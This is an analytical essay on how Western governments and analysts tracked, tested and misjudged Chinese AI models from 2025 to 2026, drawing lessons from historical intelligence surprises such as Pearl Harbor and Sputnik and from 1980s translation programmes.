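In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI and told it to lead evaluations of American and adversary AI systems, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, recommended that CAISI publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. It also recommended that the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI and two White House bodies "prioritize,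 collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects".

The word "distribute" matters because Fist and The Cipher Brief had both complained that information wasn't reaching decision-makers. But the administration listed agencies without describing methods, so it is unclear how much it meant them to read Chinese papers or news. Whatever the agencies have produced since is probably classified.

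CAISI published the first results from its own tests of R1 more than eight months after DeepSeek released the model. It has since started publishing results much faster.

| Model | Release | CAISI's results | Days between | What CAISI tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 | Capability, cost, security, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Capability, censorship |
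| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most | Capability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | July 2026 | 22 or more | Capability, security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Cyber capability only |

CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 8 July but cited a company valuation from 17 July, so the delay was probably at least 31 days. Fist had said that a competent government team could have tested R1 within days. CAISI met that standard with K3, but with a much narrower test, which it ran jointly with AISI.

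UK AISI tested open-weight models internally during 2025 but did not publish its first comparison until July 2026. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used external data to estimate a gap of four to eight months. Epoch AI also began publishing a running comparison of Chinese and American models.

Testers can do nearly all of this without knowing Chinese. The main exception is testing for censorship. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7% in English. Such a test helps people decide whether to use the model, but it doesn't help predict what Moonshot will release next.

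Monitoring also expanded to computing power, which model tests do not cover. In June 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which organizes a Washington AI conference, published details of 207 Chinese AI data centers, including their addresses, computing capacity and the main companies involved, according to The Washington Times. Compiling the list presumably took a lot of Chinese-language material.

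In December, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) profiled four families of Chinese open-weight models, the companies' business strategies, and the government's support for them. It also said that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead" of their counterparts elsewhere. For open-weight models, that was right. Epoch gives Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025 a score of 145.26, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss from August 139.64. But the best closed American model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 153.99, and China's overall lag in December was almost nine months. An official who read only the summary could have overestimated Chinese AI, even though the five people who wrote the paper knew the subject far better than most people in Washington.

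### Kimi K2 and the government's first test

K2 came out before most of the new monitoring existed, so the reaction to it is closer to a baseline for surprise without that monitoring. In late July 2025, The Washington Times wrote that China's "unexpected advances" had baffled top American researchers, and that many in the industry had taken DeepSeek as a warning and then become complacent again.

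Some officials had expected Chinese companies to do well, but only in a general way. In May, Mike Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told the newspaper that American restrictions would push Chinese engineers to find unusual solutions. K2, a large language model like the leading American systems, drew a lot of interest from developers because they could download it.

Shortly after K2 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indefinitely delayed the company's open-weight model. He said it needed more safety tests, but some observers suspected that K2 had helped prompt the delay. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, only weeks later, on 5 August, which fits either explanation.

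CAISI's first evaluation came at the end of September. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The results supported his claim about DeepSeek, as the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1.

But DeepSeek, which had surprised Washington in January, was the only Chinese company CAISI evaluated, and by summer it no longer had the best Chinese model. V3.1 scores 138.53 on Epoch's index, almost seven points below Qwen3, which had come out a month earlier. Seven points is more than five months of progress at the usual American pace. Anyone who judged Chinese AI by V3.1 would have underestimated it, as people had before R1.

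In December, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, the successor to Moonshot's July model. It called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Some of CAISI's detailed scores suggest a larger improvement. K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of one set of cyber tasks, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, and scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test. But it did no better than V3.1 on a second set of cyber tasks.

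### DeepSeek V4

By April 2026, officials had been told roughly what to expect from Chinese laboratories. Kyle Chan told a House committee on 16 April that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier "by several months or more" (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). He also said that Chinese companies, short of chips and money, were focusing on efficiency.

DeepSeek released V4 that month and claimed big improvements in knowledge, reasoning and carrying out long tasks by itself. The eight-month lag that CAISI measured fits Chan's description better than the two-month lag that DeepSeek's own results imply.

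In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. But V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An official who remembered only the September finding would have been wrong about relative cost, the issue that had alarmed investors in 2025.

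AISI found an even larger price difference. At advertised prices, one full-length attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

In a September overview of Chinese AI, The Korea Times described K3 as a surprise and said GLM-5.2 had raised eyebrows, but it mostly repeated DeepSeek's own description of V4. This is weak evidence that V4 was less of a surprise. If so, better preparation could explain it, but so could the fact that V4 was further behind the frontier than the two later models.

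### GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is the clearest case of an official giving a good estimate in advance. On 4 June, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. Zhipu (now Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 twelve days later, and AISI put it four to seven months behind in cyber. An estimate based on earlier models was enough to get this nearly right, without any need to know Zhipu's plans.

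Zhipu claimed much more, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only 19 days earlier. GLM-5.2 also topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models write and run code with little supervision.

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 42% on the private PortBench test, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had scored 44% two months before, so Chinese models had made no measurable progress on this test. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release and about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

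On CAISI's figures, China's lag fell from eight months to six between April and June. Part of that fall may come from a change in the tests. The V4 evaluation included abstract puzzles, on which V4 did badly, but CAISI listed no abstract reasoning test among its GLM-5.2 results. On the eight benchmarks CAISI gave for both models, GLM-5.2 clearly beat V4 on only one, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Scores on the other seven differed by about two percentage points or less. The narrowing in cyber is better supported, because CAISI and AISI agree that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind there, at least on shorter tasks.

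Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January to $65 billion by 17 July. Investors had access to Zhipu's claims and the public rankings for weeks before CAISI's results came out.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, with results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Of the benchmarks, 24 covered images or agentic tasks. None covered cyber, and scaling01 thought none seriously tested mathematics. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

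Whether this counted as catching up depended on the index. By scaling01's calculation, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems. On the ECI, K3's preliminary score of 155.5 put it between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which made it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The ECI estimate has an uncertainty range equal to about three and a half months of American progress, and it relies partly on Moonshot's own results.

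That estimate is close to what someone following the earlier tests would have expected. A month earlier, GLM-5.2 had been four to seven months behind, so another strong Chinese model about five months behind fit the trend. The surprise came from the rankings and Moonshot's choice of tests, which both made K3 look closer to the frontier.

A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered cyber capabilities, which Moonshot had left out. The two institutes asked models to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did not achieve it in any.

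In AISI's simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which means that a model anyone could soon download was capable of attacking a small, weakly defended company without human help. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not mean K3 could break into a well-protected company.

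The Decoder covered these results in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but people had already formed first impressions of K3. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, published the same day as the government assessment, reported a sharp market reaction to K3 and compared it with the reaction to DeepSeek. By then, American officials had raised the possibility of sanctions over the alleged theft of models.

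Two months later, The Korea Times still wrote that K3 had taken Silicon Valley by surprise. By then six more models had overtaken K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, leaving it ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Rank is a crude measure, though, because one company can take several places and the ninth model may be only a few points behind the third.

In July, the commentator scaling01 wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had presumably finished training stronger models, and that nobody would be talking about China catching up if they had released them. K3 did later fall to ninth in the ranking, but the talk didn't stop. In the article that reported the fall, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University still called the American lead "narrow and fragile".

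Nvidia's share-price loss after K3 was about a quarter of its loss after R1 in 2025. The smaller loss could mean investors were better informed, but K3 also came without a startling cost claim, and investors had already seen Nvidia recover from one Chinese surprise. Press language changed much less. Reporters described unexpected Chinese advances in July 2025 and a surprised Silicon Valley in September 2026, although far more test results were available by then.

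### What Chinese researchers said in January 2026

Six months before K3, some of China's leading AI researchers were publicly pessimistic at AGI-Next, a Tsinghua University conference in Beijing. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years.

Lin's main reason was computing power. He said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese ones and could use much of it for research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned that the gap might be widening despite the popularity of Chinese open models, because American companies had many models they had not released. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful, pointing to how quickly Chinese companies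 had become world leaders in electric cars.

These remarks reached English readers within days. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) appeared on 13 January and drew on the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* credited Bloomberg and Reuters. Liang's second interview, by comparison, had taken about 19 weeks to appear in English.

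The English accounts differed on some points, however. The Decoder attributed the 20% estimate to Lin alone, while eWeek presented it as the view of several speakers. According to The Decoder, Yao thought three to five years was a realistic time for China to catch up. eWeek reported him saying only that the world's leading AI company could be Chinese within that time. A policy adviser who wanted to rely on either statement would have needed to check the original Chinese.

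It is also hard to know how frank the speakers were. Companies that want more chips have a reason to emphasize their shortage. Washington had recently approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to hold off buying. Tang had a reason to sound confident, since Zhipu had listed in Hong Kong days before. That makes his caution more credible than Lin's complaint about computing power.

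The public gap narrowed in the first half of 2026, both in Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models and in AISI's cyber tests. This goes against the simplest reading of Tang's warning, but Tang was talking about models that outsiders could not test. One example soon supported him. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company launched it, according to scaling01. Whether the hidden part of the lead has grown since then is unknown.

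Lin's forecast runs until at least 2029, so it is too early to judge it. In scaling01's projections of current trends, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on the ECI.

The stories about K3 in The Korea Times and ChinaTechNews.com did not mention what Lin and Tang had said. Their remarks might have calmed readers who feared that China was about to take the lead, but the remarks would have been little use for predicting K3 or GLM-5.2, which Tang's company released five months after his warning. Liang had been just as frank about China's weaknesses in July 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 six months later.

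## What better monitoring could have changed, judgment by judgment

Monitoring before January 2025 would have been worth paying for if it had corrected somebody's mistake in time to change what they did. Four mistakes are documented well enough to check. For each, the table lists the step between publication and decision to which it belongs and the earliest date the cheapest remedy could have worked.

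| Mistake | Step that failed | Cheapest remedy | Earliest date | Decision it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, 27 January 2025: DeepSeek's costs make Nvidia worth far less | Understanding | An engineer's summary of the V3 report | December 2024 | Some sales of chip shares |
| Schmidt, May 2024: China is two to three years behind | Noticing or understanding | A dated list of test scores | November 2023 | None known |
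| Washington, 2024: little attention to DeepSeek | Passing on | A short memo from someone who had tested the models | May 2024 | Briefing of the new administration |
| Laboratories, 2024: the first follower will be American | Understanding | A separate forecast for Chinese companies | Before September 2024 | What OpenAI told officials |

### Investors in January 2025

In December 2024, a bank could have paid an engineer to spend an afternoon reading the V3 report and then sent its clients a one-page note explaining that the $5.6 million covered a single training run.

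It is hard to say how much selling this would have prevented. Nvidia regained roughly $260 billion in market value the next day, and if the buyers were all correcting the same misreading, that sum is a crude estimate of the misreading's effect. But share prices often rebound after a steep fall, even when no one's understanding has improved. An investor who read the figure correctly might also have sold on Monday morning, expecting others to panic. The engineer's page also could not have shown whether cheaper training would raise or lower demand for chips.

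### Schmidt in May 2024

Schmidt could have found reason to doubt his estimate of two to three years without a Chinese source. In November 2023, the Chinese model Yi-34B had performed about as well as an American model eleven months older. One comparison doesn't establish a trend, but an assistant who kept a dated list of such comparisons would have had reason to question the estimate. The list would have been rougher than Epoch's index, which had not yet been published, because it would have relied on individual benchmarks.

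Asking people in China might have reinforced his mistake, since the researchers who spoke to Toner, Xiao and Ding in 2023 had given almost the same figure.

No known decision depended on his remark, which he made as a private citizen. He later corrected it himself, and the list would only have brought that correction forward by about seven months.

### Washington in 2024

If Washington was as unaware of DeepSeek as Chau remembers, officials could have learned from a memo what SemiAnalysis and Clark had already published about V2. But the memo would have come too late to affect DeepSeek's main stock of chips, since the company had bought most of them legally and BIS had cut off H800 exports to China seven months before V2. To stop those purchases, officials would have had to restrict the A800 and H800 in late 2022 or early 2023, which they could have done without having heard of DeepSeek.

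A warning could have been more useful during the change of administration. A team like the one Fist proposes could have tested R1's preview and put a page in the briefing papers for Trump's staff, who would then have expected a Chinese model to match o1 within months. But two months' notice might not have changed what Trump said about DeepSeek.

The page would also have competed with many others for readers' time. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) recalls that even as a low-level member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work.

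### The laboratories' forecast

OpenAI predicted fairly well when its first follower would appear, but assumed the follower would be American. It could easily have made a separate forecast for Chinese companies by listing the likely ones and giving each a probability. DeepSeek's V2 was already public, so DeepSeek would have been an obvious company to include.

OpenAI's briefing to officials before it released o1-preview would have been better if it had given Chinese companies even a 25% chance of being the next to build a similar model. Officials could then have asked what they would do about export controls if that happened. The main evidence that OpenAI underestimated Chinese companies is one employee's recollection, so other laboratories may have judged better.

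### Signals and noise

The dates in the table depend on hindsight, because nothing in May 2024 marked DeepSeek as the company that would matter the following January. An analyst at the time could see DeepSeek's V2, but also price cuts by ByteDance and Alibaba, new products from Zhipu, and Yi-34B, which 01.AI had released six months earlier.

Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the classic study of this problem, asks how the United States could have had so many warnings of the Japanese attack in December 1941 and still been unprepared. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves. As History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarizes the argument, some of the intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor, but some pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Wohlstetter called the mass of incomplete and conflicting information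 "noise". A signal is information that does point to what is coming, but before the event it looks much like the noise.

American planners also had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. People who assumed that nobody could build a frontier model without the best chips had a similar reason to discount DeepSeek.

The economist Thomas Schelling added several less intellectual causes in his foreword to the book. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes his list, which includes procrastination, internal disagreement, bad luck, and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. Schelling also observed that people often fail to act "until they are sure it is the occasion", when it is usually too late, a description that fits Washington's response to DeepSeek fairly well.

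Betts is more pessimistic about remedies. He argues that reorganizing intelligence agencies cannot prevent major failures, because evidence is ambiguous and leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Appointing a devil's advocate or merging agencies either takes time leaders do not have or creates new problems. After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, proposed Israeli reforms included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. The United States already had close equivalents of both, and its agencies had also failed to foresee the war.

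This is a reason to expect little from reorganizations such as the Techno-Economic Intelligence Center that The Cipher Brief proposes. But Betts was mainly concerned with wars, in which the enemy tries to hide its plans. Deception was a much smaller problem with DeepSeek, which published its work, although an analyst still had to decide which papers to read.

### An example with invented numbers

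The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 Chinese developers are building large models and exactly one will reach the frontier. An analyst with no other information gives each a 1% chance. Suppose also that 90% of future leaders attract favorable press profiles and local subsidies, compared with 20% of other developers. A future leader is then 4.5 times as likely as another developer to attract both.

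The analyst can update the probability with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by that ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign for the future leader ÷ chance of the sign for another developer).

If a developer shows the sign, the odds that it is the right one rise from 1:99 to 4.5:99, a probability of 4.5 ÷ 103.5, or about 4%. The analyst now has a list of about 21 developers that probably includes the right one.

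If the future leader is 30 times more likely than other developers to have published a strong model, and this sign is independent of the first, the odds become 135 to 99, a probability of about 58%. Independence here means that, among developers of the same kind, those with press profiles are no more likely than the rest to have published a strong model.

The model is much stronger evidence than the press profiles and subsidies. By itself, it would raise the probability from 1% to 23%. Adding the press profiles and subsidies, which looked almost worthless at first, then raises it to 58%. This is a good argument for collecting weak signals from Chinese sources, provided that somebody combines them with technical evidence.

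The argument fails if the signs are not independent. If journalists profile a company because it has just released a good model, the analyst learns nothing new from the profile and the probability stays at 23%. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies this kind of updating to Pearl Harbor, allows for correlated signals.

It also treats the warning as a decision, because an analyst can alert the decision-maker now or wait to learn more. How sure the analyst needs to be depends on how the decision-maker would respond. If a response costs $1 million and saves $10 million when the warning is right, it is worth making if the warning has more than a 10% chance of being right. Testing an open-weight model might cost $10,000, and if it saved the same $10 million, it would be worth doing above 0.1%. The analyst could therefore justify testing every model from the 21 companies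 on the first list, but should wait for the second sign before recommending anything expensive.

### The indicators proposed after DeepSeek

Like the first sign in the example, most of The Cipher Brief's indicators fitted many other Chinese companies too. The essay's two clues about location are weaker still. It mentions DeepSeek's presence in Zhongguancun, a technology district in Beijing, and its headquarters in Hangzhou, but a large share of China's AI industry has an address in one of those two cities. Hangzhou's computing vouchers would also have drawn attention to Alibaba, which is based there too, and the essay does not say that DeepSeek received any.

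Liang's first interview included a much better indicator, an estimate that no more than five Chinese companies had over 10,000 advanced processors. If five of the 100 invented developers had that many, and the future leader had to be one of them, each of the five would have a 20% chance of being the leader. That is almost as informative as the strong model, and it was public in Chinese in May 2023, a year before V2. An analyst could not multiply the two signs' effects on the odds, though, because companies with many chips are more likely to publish strong models.

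The example oversimplifies by assuming a single winner, when Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have all come close to the frontier since R1. The calculation also gives no date. An analyst who was 58% confident in DeepSeek in May 2024 would still not have known whether to expect a match for o1 in January 2025 or January 2026, especially since OpenAI had not yet released o1.

### The warnings before Sputnik

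The CIA had the same trouble with dates before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the agency's warnings through declassified documents. In December 1955, a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal assessment for senior officials, predicted that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. Another estimate, in March 1957, said they could do it that year.

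Much of the evidence was public. The Soviet Union announced in 1955 that it would launch satellites, shortly after the United States had done the same. In summer 1957 a Soviet scientist told the press that the launch would come "in the next few months". But conflicting signals continued until the launch. The program's lead scientist had suggested in 1956 that the satellite might not be ready in time, and on 30 September 1957, four days before the launch, the CIA published a report that left the impression a launch was not imminent.

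The warnings had little effect on the most important decision, which was the choice of satellite project. CIA officials had been urging the government since 1954 to launch first for prestige, and their lobbying probably helped start an American satellite program. But in fall 1955 the administration chose the Navy's Vanguard project, which would carry better instruments but would not be ready before 1958. The Army had proposed launching a year sooner with its existing Redstone rocket. President Eisenhower had heard the prestige argument and was not convinced; he wanted a scientific program that would look peaceful and would not slow down or expose military missiles.

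Photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown Eisenhower that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles, so he did not treat Sputnik as a military emergency. But he chose not to reveal the photographs, and neither the press nor the public believed his reassurances. The CIA had told only a few senior members of Congress about the satellite, and a congressman who was probably not one of them accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch".

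CIA staff later reviewed the accuracy of the estimates and the evidence behind them, but not whether a better estimate would have changed Eisenhower's choice of rocket. One review found that the March 1957 estimate had rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. Another noted that the agency had said the Soviets *could* launch a satellite that year, not that they would. Herbert Scoville, one of the CIA's leading scientists, said in 1961 that the agency had "guessed right, but still did not succeed", and thought that harder facts would have been more persuasive. They may have been more persuasive about the launch date, but Eisenhower had rejected the idea that the date mattered.

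Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, so their conclusion that there was no intelligence failure deserves some caution. They do show convincingly that people long took the public's shock as evidence that the government hadn't known, and were wrong. Some accounts of DeepSeek may repeat that mistake, but it will be hard to tell while the agencies' 2024 reports remain classified.

### The effort to translate Japanese research

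In the 1980s Americans worried about Japan much as they now worry about China. The Japanese Technical Literature Act, which President Reagan signed on 14 August 1986, set up a Commerce Department program to make Japanese research easier to get in the United States. In his signing statement (Reagan Library, 1986), Reagan credited part of Japan's success in fields such as semiconductors and robotics to its national effort to translate and apply foreign research.

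The United States had little existing capacity to translate or read technical Japanese. The National Technical Information Service (NTIS), the department's clearinghouse for research reports, had to cover its costs from sales. Translation cost about $100 per 1,000 words, and NTIS translated only three Japanese documents in 1985, according to the National Academies. English versions often appeared three to five years after the work they described. Greene's *Japanese Translation Gets Boost* reports the NTIS director's estimate that no more than 300 American scientists and engineers could read technical Japanese. Only 200 of Japan's roughly 10,000 scientific and industrial journals were available entirely in English.

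The U.S. *Japanese Technical Literature Act of 1986* required the Secretary of Commerce to publish an annual directory of translations and translation services, and to encourage companies and professional societies to translate more. A directory helps someone who already wants Japanese research to find it, but does little for an official who doesn't know that a Japanese laboratory has done something important.

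The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, came closest to measuring results. Its *Foreign Technology* (1992) examined five federal systems for collecting foreign technical information, including NTIS. GAO interviewed people who had played a major role in drawing up three official lists of technologies critical to the United States. They said they had not directly used information from any of the three systems available at the time. They found the clearinghouses' material too old or too general, and relied mostly on briefings, their own agencies' experts and discussions with each other. At the Defense and Commerce departments, those experts visited foreign laboratories and attended conferences.

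Demand from industry was also weak. The market for foreign research grew much more slowly than NTIS had expected. Translating a 150-page Japanese document usually cost $6,000 to $8,000, which small companies could seldom afford. Many of the high-technology companies that might have paid already had their own arrangements in Japan.

GAO's finding covers one kind of decision and foreign information in general, so it is not an evaluation of the translation act. GAO asked officials whether they had used the material, which is easier to establish than whether better material would have changed their list. Still, it is discouraging that so few people used the systems for such a suitable task.

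One of the five systems came close to what people now want for Chinese AI. Project SOCRATES, which the Defense Intelligence Agency ran from 1984 to 1990, was meant to track how many years each technologically important country was ahead of or behind the United States. It drew on more than 1,000 commercial databases as well as secret intelligence. The agency found it slow and expensive, and canceled it when the Pentagon cut its budget. People involved in the project gave GAO another reason, that senior officials thought its reports promoted an "industrial policy" they opposed. The agency withheld a report on high-definition television for the same reason. Even an accurate measure of the lag could meet this resistance today if it seemed to support the side officials oppose in the argument over export controls.

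### What more monitoring would cost

False alarms can make a later warning less effective. Betts gives the example of David Elazar, Israel's military chief of staff in 1973. Israel's commanders thought an attack was more likely in May than they did in October. None came in May, and Elazar lost so much credibility that he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. An agency that had announced in May 2024 that DeepSeek was about to match the American frontier would have looked foolish in September, when OpenAI released o1-preview and no Chinese company had anything like it. Officials might then have ignored its warning about R1's preview in November.

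The opposite habit, always predicting that nothing will happen, produces a better accuracy record. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. He said he had been wrong only twice. His success rate was about 96%, but his forecasts would have been useless to anyone preparing for either world war. An analyst who said every month that no Chinese company would match the best American model that month would have a similarly high success rate.

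False alarms also increase with the number of fields monitored. The Cipher Brief recommends that the agencies follow microelectronics, advanced networks, biotechnology, energy and advanced manufacturing. If each field resembled the invented example, the first sign would flag about 100 companies across the five fields, and at most five would be the right ones. Someone with technical knowledge of the relevant field would have to check each company.

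More translation would also bring in more promotional material. The same essay mentions Chinese companies' claims of major breakthroughs in quantum technology without saying whether anyone had confirmed them. An accurate translation of a flattering profile would repeat its exaggerations, and a reader who trusted DeepSeek's own figures for V4 would have thought the model much closer to the frontier than independent testers did. More reading can also correct exaggerated fears. Morris describes war games in which colleagues playing China proposed early nuclear strikes on American targets, although this contradicted both China's past conduct and its military textbooks.

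Machine translation has removed most of the expense of translating documents. A 150-page document is perhaps 100,000 tokens in each language. At the lowest price DeepSeek charged for V2, a language model could translate it for a fraction of a yuan, and a service 100 times more expensive would charge about $3. Software could have produced a usable draft translation of Liang's second interview the day it came out, months before the English translation appeared.

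Somebody would still have had to pick that interview out of everything else published in Chinese that day. Software can search for particular claims, such as a company saying it owns 10,000 advanced chips, but people have to decide which claims are worth searching for and check the ones it finds. To check whether V2's prices were profitable, for example, Patel and Nishball needed to know what it costs to run a server in China, which they would not have learned from a translation of DeepSeek's announcements.
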